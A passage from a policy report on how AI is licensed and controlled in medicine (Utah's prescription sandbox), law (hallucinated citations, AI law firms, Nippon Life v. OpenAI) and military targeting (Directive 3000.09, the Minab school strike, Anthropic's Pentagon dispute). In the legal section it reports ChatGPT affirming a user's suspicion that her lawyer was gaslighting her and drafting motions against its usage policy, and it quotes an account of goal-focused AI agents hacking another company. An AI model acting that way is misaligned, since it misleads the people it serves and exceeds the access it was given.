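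In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, Doctronic's founders replied that the existing system is the greater danger, because 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Co-founder Matt Pavelle has put the share due to trouble getting a prescription at about 30%, including patients who can't afford the drug.

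Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, thought the pilot deserved serious analysis, given the shortage of doctors in rural Utah, and that most of its drugs were low risk. But the Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports her concerns that there was little information about how well the system performed, that no independent evaluation was planned, that the company's terms of service disclaimed liability, and that patients who no longer see a doctor for renewals miss a chance at preventive care. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that she also warned of scope creep, in which approval for one use of AI quickly leads to many more.

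### What the state changed

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed several of these complaints in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6. Its main subject was whether the software should have to see a patient's health record. The strictest option would have barred a renewal unless Doctronic could retrieve the record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. The office instead requires Doctronic to recommend one or the other on the first or second visit. If the patient declines, Doctronic records why and can go ahead with the renewal.

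The office defended this by comparing the software with ordinary practice. Clinicians often clear refill requests from a queue with little individual review, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. A strict rule would hold the AI to a higher standard than any of these practices. It would also shut out some of the roughly 22% of Utah adults who, by one estimate, have no regular doctor.

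In the same memorandum, though, the office conceded that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's patients have. A pharmacist at the counter can also see the patient and may remember her. The office's main reassurance was that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone, for which the office went on to propose a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, it proposed questions about bleeding, regular physician visits and current laboratory results. It proposed no such condition for lisinopril, so the woman's potassium result could still go unseen.

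The office was firmer about Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and not applying the other two terms to renewals in the pilot. It now forbids companies in the sandbox from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to self-insure. Courts have not yet ruled on how these terms and requirements would apply after an injury.

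The board has more say than it did in January. It now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the office and receives new proposals before they are approved. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the board, lists Mello as an outside adviser.

### What Utah cannot waive

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah's sandbox can suspend state rules but leaves federal requirements in place (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). She asked whether the software in Utah's newest prescribing pilot is a medical device that needs FDA review, and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe.

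On the second question, the office argues that a licensed practitioner still issues every order, either directly or through a protocol that physicians set for the AI. That is plainly true while a physician reads each renewal. Once the software acts alone, it will depend on whether a physician's approval of a set of rules counts as ordering a particular patient's lisinopril, which no court has decided.

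The FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This does not amount to authorization, and the agency could still decide to intervene. Under the agreement, the company bears the risk and must obtain any federal permission it needs.

### More pilots and no new statute

Utah has approved more pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy, though neither pilot had started by October 8, 2026. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the experiment.

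Nolla Health's pilot, which began in September, goes beyond renewals. Its app assesses acne in adults and issues first prescriptions for creams and other topical treatments. It chooses from a preapproved set using facial photographs and the patient's answers. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. The office describes a stricter test, in which two physicians check each prescription at first and the software can act alone only after at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases.

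A wrong acne cream does less harm than a wrong blood thinner, which may justify the lower mark. But Utah had reassured critics of Doctronic by stressing that the software never starts a treatment, and within a year the state had approved software that does. Mello's warning about scope creep looks well founded. Nolla's use of photographs also makes Gerke's question about devices more pressing, because the FDA's exemption for software that advises clinicians does not cover software that analyzes medical images.

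In early November 2026 the Doctronic pilot was still in its first phase, with a practitioner approving every prescription renewal. Its original 12 months had ended in late October. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, while the office's published answers now allow two. According to those answers, the office decides whether the pilot continues. There is no mention of an extension in the answers or in the press coverage of the pilot.

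Utah has no statute that authorizes AI to prescribe. The recent AI laws the office lists deal with disclosure, mental health chatbots, deepfakes and social media data. The software's permission to renew prescriptions comes entirely from the sandbox, and only the legislature or an agency's formal rulemaking can make that permission permanent.

The office has begun to consider a permanent system and has asked the board to help it assess four options, along with about 40 new pilot proposals. One option would keep AI under a physician's supervision, another would rely on structured clinical trials, and a third would monitor each AI model throughout its life. The fourth, based on how doctors qualify, would have the FDA evaluate the AI's training, the state monitor a "digital residency", and the Division of Professional Licensing enforce the rules after that.

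## Who may give legal advice, and where does AI fit?

Law has no equivalent of the FDA that must review a legal chatbot before the public uses it, so in the United States nearly all control over legal advice comes from licensing. Practicing law without a license, known as unauthorized practice, is a crime in many states. Legislatures first wrote the rule against it for individuals and later extended it to companies. Courts have only begun to consider how it applies to software that discusses users' cases with them.

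### Information and advice

States define the practice of law differently and often vaguely. Representing someone else in court always counts, and drafting legal documents for them usually does. Advice is harder to define, but the usual test is whether someone applies the law to a particular person's situation. Suppose a man is sued over an old credit card debt. A court clerk may tell him how many days he has to reply and hand him the form. If she reads his papers and tells him the debt is too old to collect and that he should say so, she has given legal advice. He may write his own reply, because people may represent themselves.

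A state's supreme court or bar usually has a committee that investigates complaints and can ask a judge for an injunction. Attorneys general and local prosecutors can also act. The threat of prosecution can be enough to stop a project. In January 2023 Joshua Browder, founder of the start-up DoNotPay, dropped a plan to have AI coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece, saying state bar officials had threatened to have him prosecuted.

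The rule that only licensed lawyers may practice law is newer than the legal profession. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, recounts that New Hampshire in 1842 gave every citizen over 21 the right to practice law, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter. Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its supreme court rejected a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, reasoning that the law protected people from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". In 1917 the state also barred corporations from providing legal services.

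Courts have already applied these laws to forms and software. In 1978 the Florida Supreme Court let a secretary, Marilyn Brumbaugh, sell divorce forms and type in what her customers had written, but forbade her to advise customers on which forms to use or how to fill them in. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that selling Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that built documents from the user's answers, was unauthorized practice. Within months, the Texas legislature exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

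A chatbot that drafts a filing for a named person takes in the person's facts, suggests an argument and writes the document, which is the kind of help Florida would not let Brumbaugh give. The developer can reply that it only supplies a tool, like a word processor, and that the user does the legal work, but that reply is weaker when the software suggests the argument.

### What the bar asks of lawyers who use AI

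A lawyer can lawfully use the same chatbot for the same draft, as long as she takes responsibility for the work. The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states adapt, explained what that involves in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion mostly applies existing duties to AI tools. Lawyers must understand a tool's limits and check its output. Before they enter a client's confidential information into a tool that learns from user input, they need the client's informed consent, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for the time she spent, even if the draft would have taken longer without AI.

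Under the opinion, the right amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", as quoted by Vaquill, a legal-data company. Courts have been stricter about filings. A California appeals court held in 2025 that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney has not personally read and verified.

Courts differ on whether AI-assisted filings need new rules. *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), from the UNC Law Library, notes that Florida amended its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, relies on the signature already required on every brief. Its advisory committee explained in December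 2025 that whoever signs a filing attests to having reviewed it, however it was prepared.

### Invented citations

The number of false citations suggests that many people sign legal filings without checking them. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI, usually cases that do not exist. It had 2,334 entries on November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

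That is a count of decisions, including those in which the court only issued a warning. Of the 1,492 American entries Vaquill broke down in October, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of them. The median amount in lawyers' cases that involved money was $3,000.

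The number of new cases has begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he mostly credits better models and tools. He told Robert that, all things considered, "I don't think there are that many cases". He may be right about invented cases, but a real case cited for something it does not hold is harder to spot, and such citations may make up a larger share of the errors as models improve.

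Penalties for citing invented cases vary widely. The first famous American case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), ended in a $5,000 fine for lawyers who had cited at least six nonexistent decisions and, when challenged, submitted ChatGPT's text of them, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. The Oregon Court of Appeals now imposes fines of $500 to $1,000 for each invented citation, according to the ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*. A federal judge in the same state ordered two lawyers to pay $110,000 in fines and fees. In June 2026 a judge in Mississippi found invented citations in both sides' briefs and removed all four lawyers from the case.

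The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) explains at length how courts reason about these cases. A family seeking asylum had hired Sethi Law Group, an immigration firm in Orange, California. Mike Singh Sethi signed an opening brief that cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed quotations to real opinions that did not contain them. The government's lawyers did not point any of this out.

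Sethi later filed a motion to correct what he called typographical errors, replacing the two cases with real ones that had similar names but did not support the argument. His colleague William Rounds appeared at the hearing and told the judges three times that nobody had used AI. Under further questioning, he conceded it was "possible" that someone had. He also disclosed that an unlicensed law graduate, not Sethi, had written the brief. No lawyer at the firm had read the cases.

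The judges then found five more citations to nonexistent cases, including "Eduardo" again, in two of Sethi's other briefs. The two lawyers accepted that their brief writers had probably used AI, against the firm's policy, and apologized. In June 2026 the court fined each of them $2,500 and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. They had to send the order to their clients, opposing counsel and the judges in all their pending cases. For two years every lawyer at the firm must state in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether AI was used. The court also sent the order to the State Bar of California. The family had won its appeal in November 2025.

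The court said that lawyers break the rules by signing and filing a false brief, however they produced it, so it was not punishing the use of AI. It said the penalty was severe because of the false denials, and that an early admission might have led to a lighter one. In a footnote, it also suggested that the firm may have broken the ban on unauthorized practice. An unlicensed assistant may draft for a lawyer only if the lawyer makes the draft part of her own work, and the court thought lawyers who had not read the cases could not do that. The same reasoning would apply to a lawyer who signs whatever a chatbot produces.

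### A license for an AI-based firm

England has gone further and allowed firms to provide legal services through software. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, authorized Garfield.Law, whose AI helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. English law lets anyone give ordinary legal advice and restricts only certain activities, including conducting litigation, so a chatbot that only gave advice might not have needed permission.

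The SRA licensed the company and not the AI model. According to the SRA, named solicitors answer for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance to protect its clients. Before approving it, the regulator looked at how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The system may not:

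- propose case law, which the SRA regards as a high-risk area for language models
- take any step that the client has not approved

Client approval limits what the software can do without permission, but it does little to catch legal mistakes, because a small business that knew how to check a court claim would have less need for Garfield. That task depends on the solicitors' supervision, which the SRA said would be heavier after the launch. The SRA's announcement did not include an accuracy threshold like the one Utah set for Legion Health's psychiatric renewals.

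Garfield won its first trial in May 2026. The judge awarded Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance consultant, the full £7,000 she claimed in unpaid fees and dismissed her client's counterclaim. According to PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court*, which cites the Financial Times, the AI drafted the witness statements and court filings for about £400, and a human barrister argued the case. The win shows that a claim of this size can be worth bringing, but one case is too few to estimate the error rate.

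Other firms have followed. Lawfairy, which the SRA also authorized in 2025, charges £149 to assess which of more than 70 immigration routes an applicant should use. Generative AI runs its interface, but fixed rules determine the legal conclusions, according to *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026). UpDoc's insulin software divides the work in a similar way. Conclusive Legal, a litigation firm that calls itself AI-powered but "human first", opened in November 2026 with the SRA's approval.

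The SRA has meanwhile become stricter about ordinary firms. It received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette. In August it published a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), which states that AI has no legal personality and that solicitors remain accountable for work done with it. English courts have begun referring lawyers to their regulators for citing false cases.

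### Arizona and Utah

Most American states would not license a company like Garfield if investors owned part of it, because their ethics rules forbid lawyers to share fees or ownership with nonlawyers. This policy makes it hard for a software company to become a law firm. The ABA reaffirmed its support for the policy in 2022, arguing that outside owners could compromise a lawyer's independent judgment.

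Arizona abolished its ban on non-lawyers owning law firms from January 2021. Its supreme court now licenses such firms as "alternative business structures", and each must appoint an Arizona lawyer to answer for compliance. The software company Eudia opened a firm built around its AI under one of these licenses in 2025. Arizona's scheme is similar to England's in that the state licenses the firm, its lawyers remain subject to discipline, and the software needs no approval.

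In August 2020, Utah's supreme court set up a regulatory sandbox for legal services, separate from the one that now covers prescriptions and several years older. It let approved companies have outside owners and use software, or people without law licenses, to give legal advice. One of them, Rasa Legal, uses software to find out whether people can clear their criminal records.

Utah's court was also unusual in measuring harm to customers. Companies had to report data on their services regularly, and the court's office looked for three kinds of harm: a wrong legal result, a right that the customer failed to use because of bad advice, and a service the customer didn't need. The office could therefore judge a company by its customers' outcomes, whether a person or software had advised them. It rated software with no lawyer involved among the riskiest categories. The court first planned a two-year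 program, then extended it to 2027, and has since tightened entry to favor companies that serve people who lack legal help.

Utah's approach is closer to certifying an AI system because it focuses on the service and its results. One weakness is that customers who got bad legal advice may never find out, and so may never complain.

### Tools the public uses directly

Most people who ask AI a legal question use a general chatbot rather than one of these firms. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers.

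One of those people is Graciela Dela Torre. In January 2024 she settled a disability claim with her employer's insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her the release she had signed prevented it. According to Nippon, she uploaded his correspondence to ChatGPT, asked whether he was gaslighting her, and got the answer that he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case, which a judge denied in February 2025.

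The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that Nippon's complaint against OpenAI lists 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in that case, followed by another lawsuit. Nippon filed the complaint in federal court in Chicago in March 2026, accusing OpenAI of practicing law without authorization, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre abuse the courts. It wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages and a permanent injunction against ChatGPT giving legal advice to individuals, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* and AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*. The complaint also points out that ChatGPT can pass a bar exam but that no state has admitted it to practice.

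OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practice law. It described the product as a helpful tool that widens access to justice, and argued that software predicting the next words cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract. Nippon replied that a company is responsible for its tool. It also quoted OpenAI's account of how its AI agents, "hyperfocused" on a goal, hacked into another company.

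Kalish thinks OpenAI's two positions conflict, but they are easier to reconcile than he allows, because a tool can be useful without intending anything. Intent also matters much less to the unauthorized-practice claim, which depends on whether OpenAI supplied a legal service. Nippon has made that claim harder to win. Kalish notes that it sued under the Illinois statute written for unlicensed individuals and not the 1917 act on corporations, which he considers the obvious fit. Nippon is also an awkward plaintiff, because the law exists to protect the person who gets the bad advice, and Nippon was on the other side of the dispute.

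As of October 9, 2026, the judge had not ruled on the motion to dismiss. Even if Nippon won the injunction it wants, OpenAI would find it hard to obey. OpenAI's usage policy already bars tailored legal advice unless a licensed professional is involved, but that evidently did not stop ChatGPT from drafting the motions.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, took narrower action against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's work and had not retained lawyers to check it. DoNotPay settled, and the FTC finalized the order in February 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not claim that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. DoNotPay may still sell legal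 documents. A similar restriction would not have affected Dela Torre's case, because ChatGPT could write her motions without claiming to be a lawyer.

New York legislators were advancing a broader bill, S7263, when Nippon sued. It would make a chatbot's owner liable for substantive advice that would be unauthorized practice if a person gave it, and users could sue for their losses. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would be no defense. The bill goes further than California's title law, though press accounts describe it as a ban on chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. Under the bill, the company could not rely on the kind of disclaimer that Texas accepted in 1999, and a chatbot might tell the man with the old credit card debt only the court's deadline.

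### Free speech and access to justice

Upsolve, a nonprofit, planned to train volunteers without law licenses, among them a pastor in the South Bronx, to give free advice to New Yorkers sued over debts. Many people sued over debts never reply and lose by default. The volunteers would have helped them fill in a one-page form issued by the courts. New York law treated this as the unauthorized practice of law, so in 2022 Upsolve and the pastor sued Letitia James, the state's attorney general, arguing that the rule violated their First Amendment right to free speech.

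Upsolve argued that advice consists of words and that the state was threatening to punish people for saying them. In 2018 the US Supreme Court had declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection. A federal judge accepted Upsolve's argument in May 2022 and barred the state from enforcing the rule against the program. He applied strict scrutiny, a constitutional test that few restrictions survive.

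The federal appeals court in New York threw out that injunction in September 2025. It agreed that the rule restricted the volunteers' speech, but held that it did so regardless of content. The state therefore faces a milder test, under which it must show that the rule serves an important interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back to the trial judge to apply that test, and did not decide whether the volunteers may give their advice.

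AI companies could not simply reuse Upsolve's argument, because Upsolve's speakers are people and courts have barely considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that chatbot output was speech. A company might do better to rely on its users' right to receive information, which does not depend on the software having rights.

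The access-to-justice argument has broader support. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. For them the realistic alternative to a chatbot is usually no help at all, so comparing a chatbot with a competent lawyer is the wrong test. Upsolve's program was attractive partly because its advice was limited to one form and one kind of lawsuit.

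The bar has several replies that do not depend on protecting lawyers' incomes. People who need legal advice often struggle to tell when it is wrong, and they may find out only after losing a right for good. A lawyer also owes her client loyalty and confidentiality, and a chatbot's developer owes neither in the same way. Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's letters. An English tribunal observed in 2026 that putting client letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, and the SRA warns that lawyers who do so may permanently destroy the client's right to keep them secret.

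The bar's strongest reply is that bad legal advice harms courts and opponents, who never chose the chatbot, as well as the person who takes it. People representing themselves account for most of the American entries in Charlotin's database, and courts can't discipline them by suspending a law license. The database omits people whom a chatbot helped to file a sound reply, so it can't show whether the public is better off. Utah's sandbox was built to collect data on such outcomes, but no regulator collects it for general chatbots, which far more people use.

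## Who certifies AI for military decisions?

No outside board licenses military judgment. The state that fields a weapon also decides whether the weapon is lawful and investigates when it kills the wrong people.

Three military controls serve some of the same purposes as licensing and product approval in other fields: a legal review of each new weapon, testing and senior approval for weapons that can act alone, and command responsibility, which makes commanders answer for their forces. States designed all three for weapons and soldiers, and they are hard to apply to software that recommends targets.

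### Legal review of new weapons

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, contains the main treaty rules on attacks. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarizes them, attackers must distinguish military objectives from civilians, avoid expected civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain (the rule of proportionality), and take feasible precautions. Article 36 requires states to apply these rules in advance. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The result may be a ban or conditions on how the force may use it.

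Each state certifies its own military AI. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I does not require a standing committee to review new weapons, according to Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026). One defense-ministry official can carry out the review, as can a commander in the field, probably with a legal adviser. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but a 2019 count found fewer than 20 known to review new weapons. The United States has not joined and says it does not regard Article 36 as binding customary law, though it reviews weapons as a matter of policy.

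AI makes the review harder even for states that conduct it seriously. The reviewers are lawyers who depend on engineers' test results, and the engineers often can't explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that simulations give only a partial picture of how such a system fails, and that data from one war may be a poor guide to the next. Buchan would use the review to tell commanders how to use a complex system lawfully, as well as whether they may have it. That seems sensible, though it demands a lot of commanders who may have only minutes to decide.

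### Testing and senior approval

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human input. The directive permits such weapons and does not require a person to approve each shot. Their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not specify what level is appropriate.

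What the directive does require is fairly demanding. Before formal development, three senior people must approve the weapon: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three must approve it again before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research. They check, among other things, that:

- the weapon finishes its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks for instructions
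- testers have tried it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves
- lawyers have completed a legal review

If the weapon's algorithms, mission, surroundings or types of target later change substantially, it goes through senior review again. The armed services must also certify that its operators are trained to use it with appropriate judgment. On paper, these rules are stricter than any that apply to American consumer health chatbots.

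Outsiders can't tell how well the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review for urgent military need. A provision of the defense act for 2026, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, requires the Pentagon to report each waiver to Congress within 30 days, with its rationale and expected duration. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive also lacks specific testing protocols for AI.

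The text may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. One aim of the memorandum is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Gallego of Arizona (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops, including friendly fire. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement for the version of January 25, 2023.

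### Command responsibility

Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol require commanders to prevent breaches of the law of war by the people under them, and to report those that happen. A commander can face punishment for a subordinate's breach if he knew of it, or had information that should have told him, and did not take the feasible steps to stop it. The United States accepts this principle but is not bound by the treaty. In 1946 it hanged the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to control his troops. NSPM-11 keeps commanders at every level personally accountable when they use AI, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

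The doctrine assumes a subordinate who breaks the law. Software can't commit a war crime, and an analyst who passes on a wrong location in good faith hasn't committed one either. Some philosophers argue that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a machine does, but the gap in accountability exists even for ordinary human error. After an American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none, reasoning that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, it punished no one. Military discipline can be severe for disobedience, but for an honest mistake involving many people it is often milder than what a medical board could do to one doctor.

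### Software that recommends targets

Most military AI that affects life-and-death decisions sifts images and intercepted signals, picks out possible targets, ranks them and suggests a weapon, but does not fire anything. The review such a system gets depends on whether the Pentagon treats it as part of a weapon.

| System | Treatment under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|
| A drone that finds and attacks vehicles without an operator's input | Testing, legal review and senior approval, twice |
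| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself while a sailor supervises | Testing and legal review, no senior approval |
| A missile that homes in on a target an operator has chosen | Testing and legal review, no senior approval |
| Software in a weapon system that shows an operator possible targets | Testing and legal review, no senior approval |
| Software that ranks targets but is not part of a weapon system | Outside the directive |

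Software in the last row is subject only to the ordinary rules for buying and testing military systems and the Pentagon's general principles for AI. Article 36 might also apply, since it covers any new "means or method of warfare", and some lawyers argue that this includes software that shapes whom a force attacks. But the drafters did not define those terms, and American policy calls for legal review of the narrower category of "weapons or weapon systems".

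*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the directive's test, which is based on what the human does, already fits software that selects targets and directs forces. Officials read it as if it applied only to drones and munitions. CSIS wants the definition to cover any agent, in a munition or on a server, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* proposes only tightening the existing terms. Neither change would do much about a system in which an officer clicks "approve" on each of several hundred suggestions, because a person still intervenes every time. Gallego came closer to that problem when he asked specifically about targeting recommendations, though his question was about friendly fire.

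The FDA's exemption for software that advises clinicians leaves a similar gap, but the exemption doesn't cover urgent decisions. The directive has no such limit, and armed forces buy targeting software largely because it is fast. Human Rights Watch cites a British prototype, Project ASGARD, whose promoters said it cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours or days to minutes. The organization argues that an army that chooses to hurry can't use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. It wants a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states can show that people are still making those decisions.

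### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to KEYT, a California television station. Bloomberg later investigated and counted at least 123 children among the dead.

The school building had once been part of a neighboring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show a wall between the two since 2015 and separate entrances for the school by early 2016, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The play area was visible on Google Earth. According to Just Security, a preliminary US military inquiry reportedly found American forces likely responsible and traced the error to an outdated target code from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder's *The US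 military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed* relays press reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

How much AI contributed to the deadly school strike in Iran is disputed. American forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven targeting system, which had Anthropic's model Claude built in, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The sources behind Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* hold people responsible. Human reviewers working from outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless someone compared old satellite photos with new ones.

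In September Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review of a strike on an Iranian school. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates the findings. By Erfan's own summary, the investigators listed overreliance on AI as one contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Outlook India reported that month that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

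These accounts are partly compatible. The target data was wrong before any AI used it, but a tool that cuts planning from days to minutes may also have left nobody with the time or habit of checking. Only the investigators' file could show whether that happened. They sent their findings to US Central Command in April, and an official told KEYT that the delay since then came from failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Members of Congress demanded the report in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released it by November 26.

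The missiles would still have hit the school if all three controls had worked as written. A Tomahawk is a lawful weapon, so it would pass a legal review. It flew to a location that people had chosen, so it did not need senior approval as an autonomous weapon. Nobody has reported that a commander knew the building was a school, so there is little basis for criminal liability under command responsibility. None of the controls requires anyone to check how old the target data is. Utah's prescription software has a much smaller version of the same weakness, since it can renew lisinopril based on what the patient says about her blood test.

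The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to check target lists against public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This would be an inexpensive test to require of any targeting system before a force uses it.

### May a supplier set limits?

Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over how the military could use Claude. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier from defense systems. Congress created the label to address sabotage by foreign adversaries.

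Part of the government's argument is that Congress and the courts determine what the armed forces may lawfully do, so a contractor has no business adding its own prohibitions. CSIS makes a related point that targeting software, like the nuclear arsenal, is too important to be held by a private company, because a chief executive's decision could then affect a war. The government also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and this was the argument that prevailed on appeal.

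Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon was punishing it for saying publicly what it would not support. The company has a commercial interest in its reputation for caution, but its engineers are well placed to judge whether the models are reliable enough for this use.

Two courts have ruled differently on whether the government could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear that case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling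 still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Both rulings could stand because the cases involve different statutes.

The appeals majority was right that depending on a model its maker can change is risky. Hospitals have the same worry about a supplier's overnight update. NSPM-11 addresses the risk more directly than a risk label does because it bars suppliers from disabling deployed models without approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. Waivers last at most a year.

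In medicine, doctors may use a device for purposes its maker never stated, but they answer to a medical board and the courts. The military, by contrast, answers to itself, and Anthropic's contract terms were one of the few limits on the military's use of Claude that came from neither the military nor the law.

Anthropic's limits were also narrow. A refusal limited to fully autonomous weapons seems to imply that the central safeguard is a human authorizing the attack, an idea Villar (2026) questions in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*. If Claude did help choose targets in Iran, it did so in a system where people made the final decisions, which Anthropic had not ruled out.

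### The UN talks

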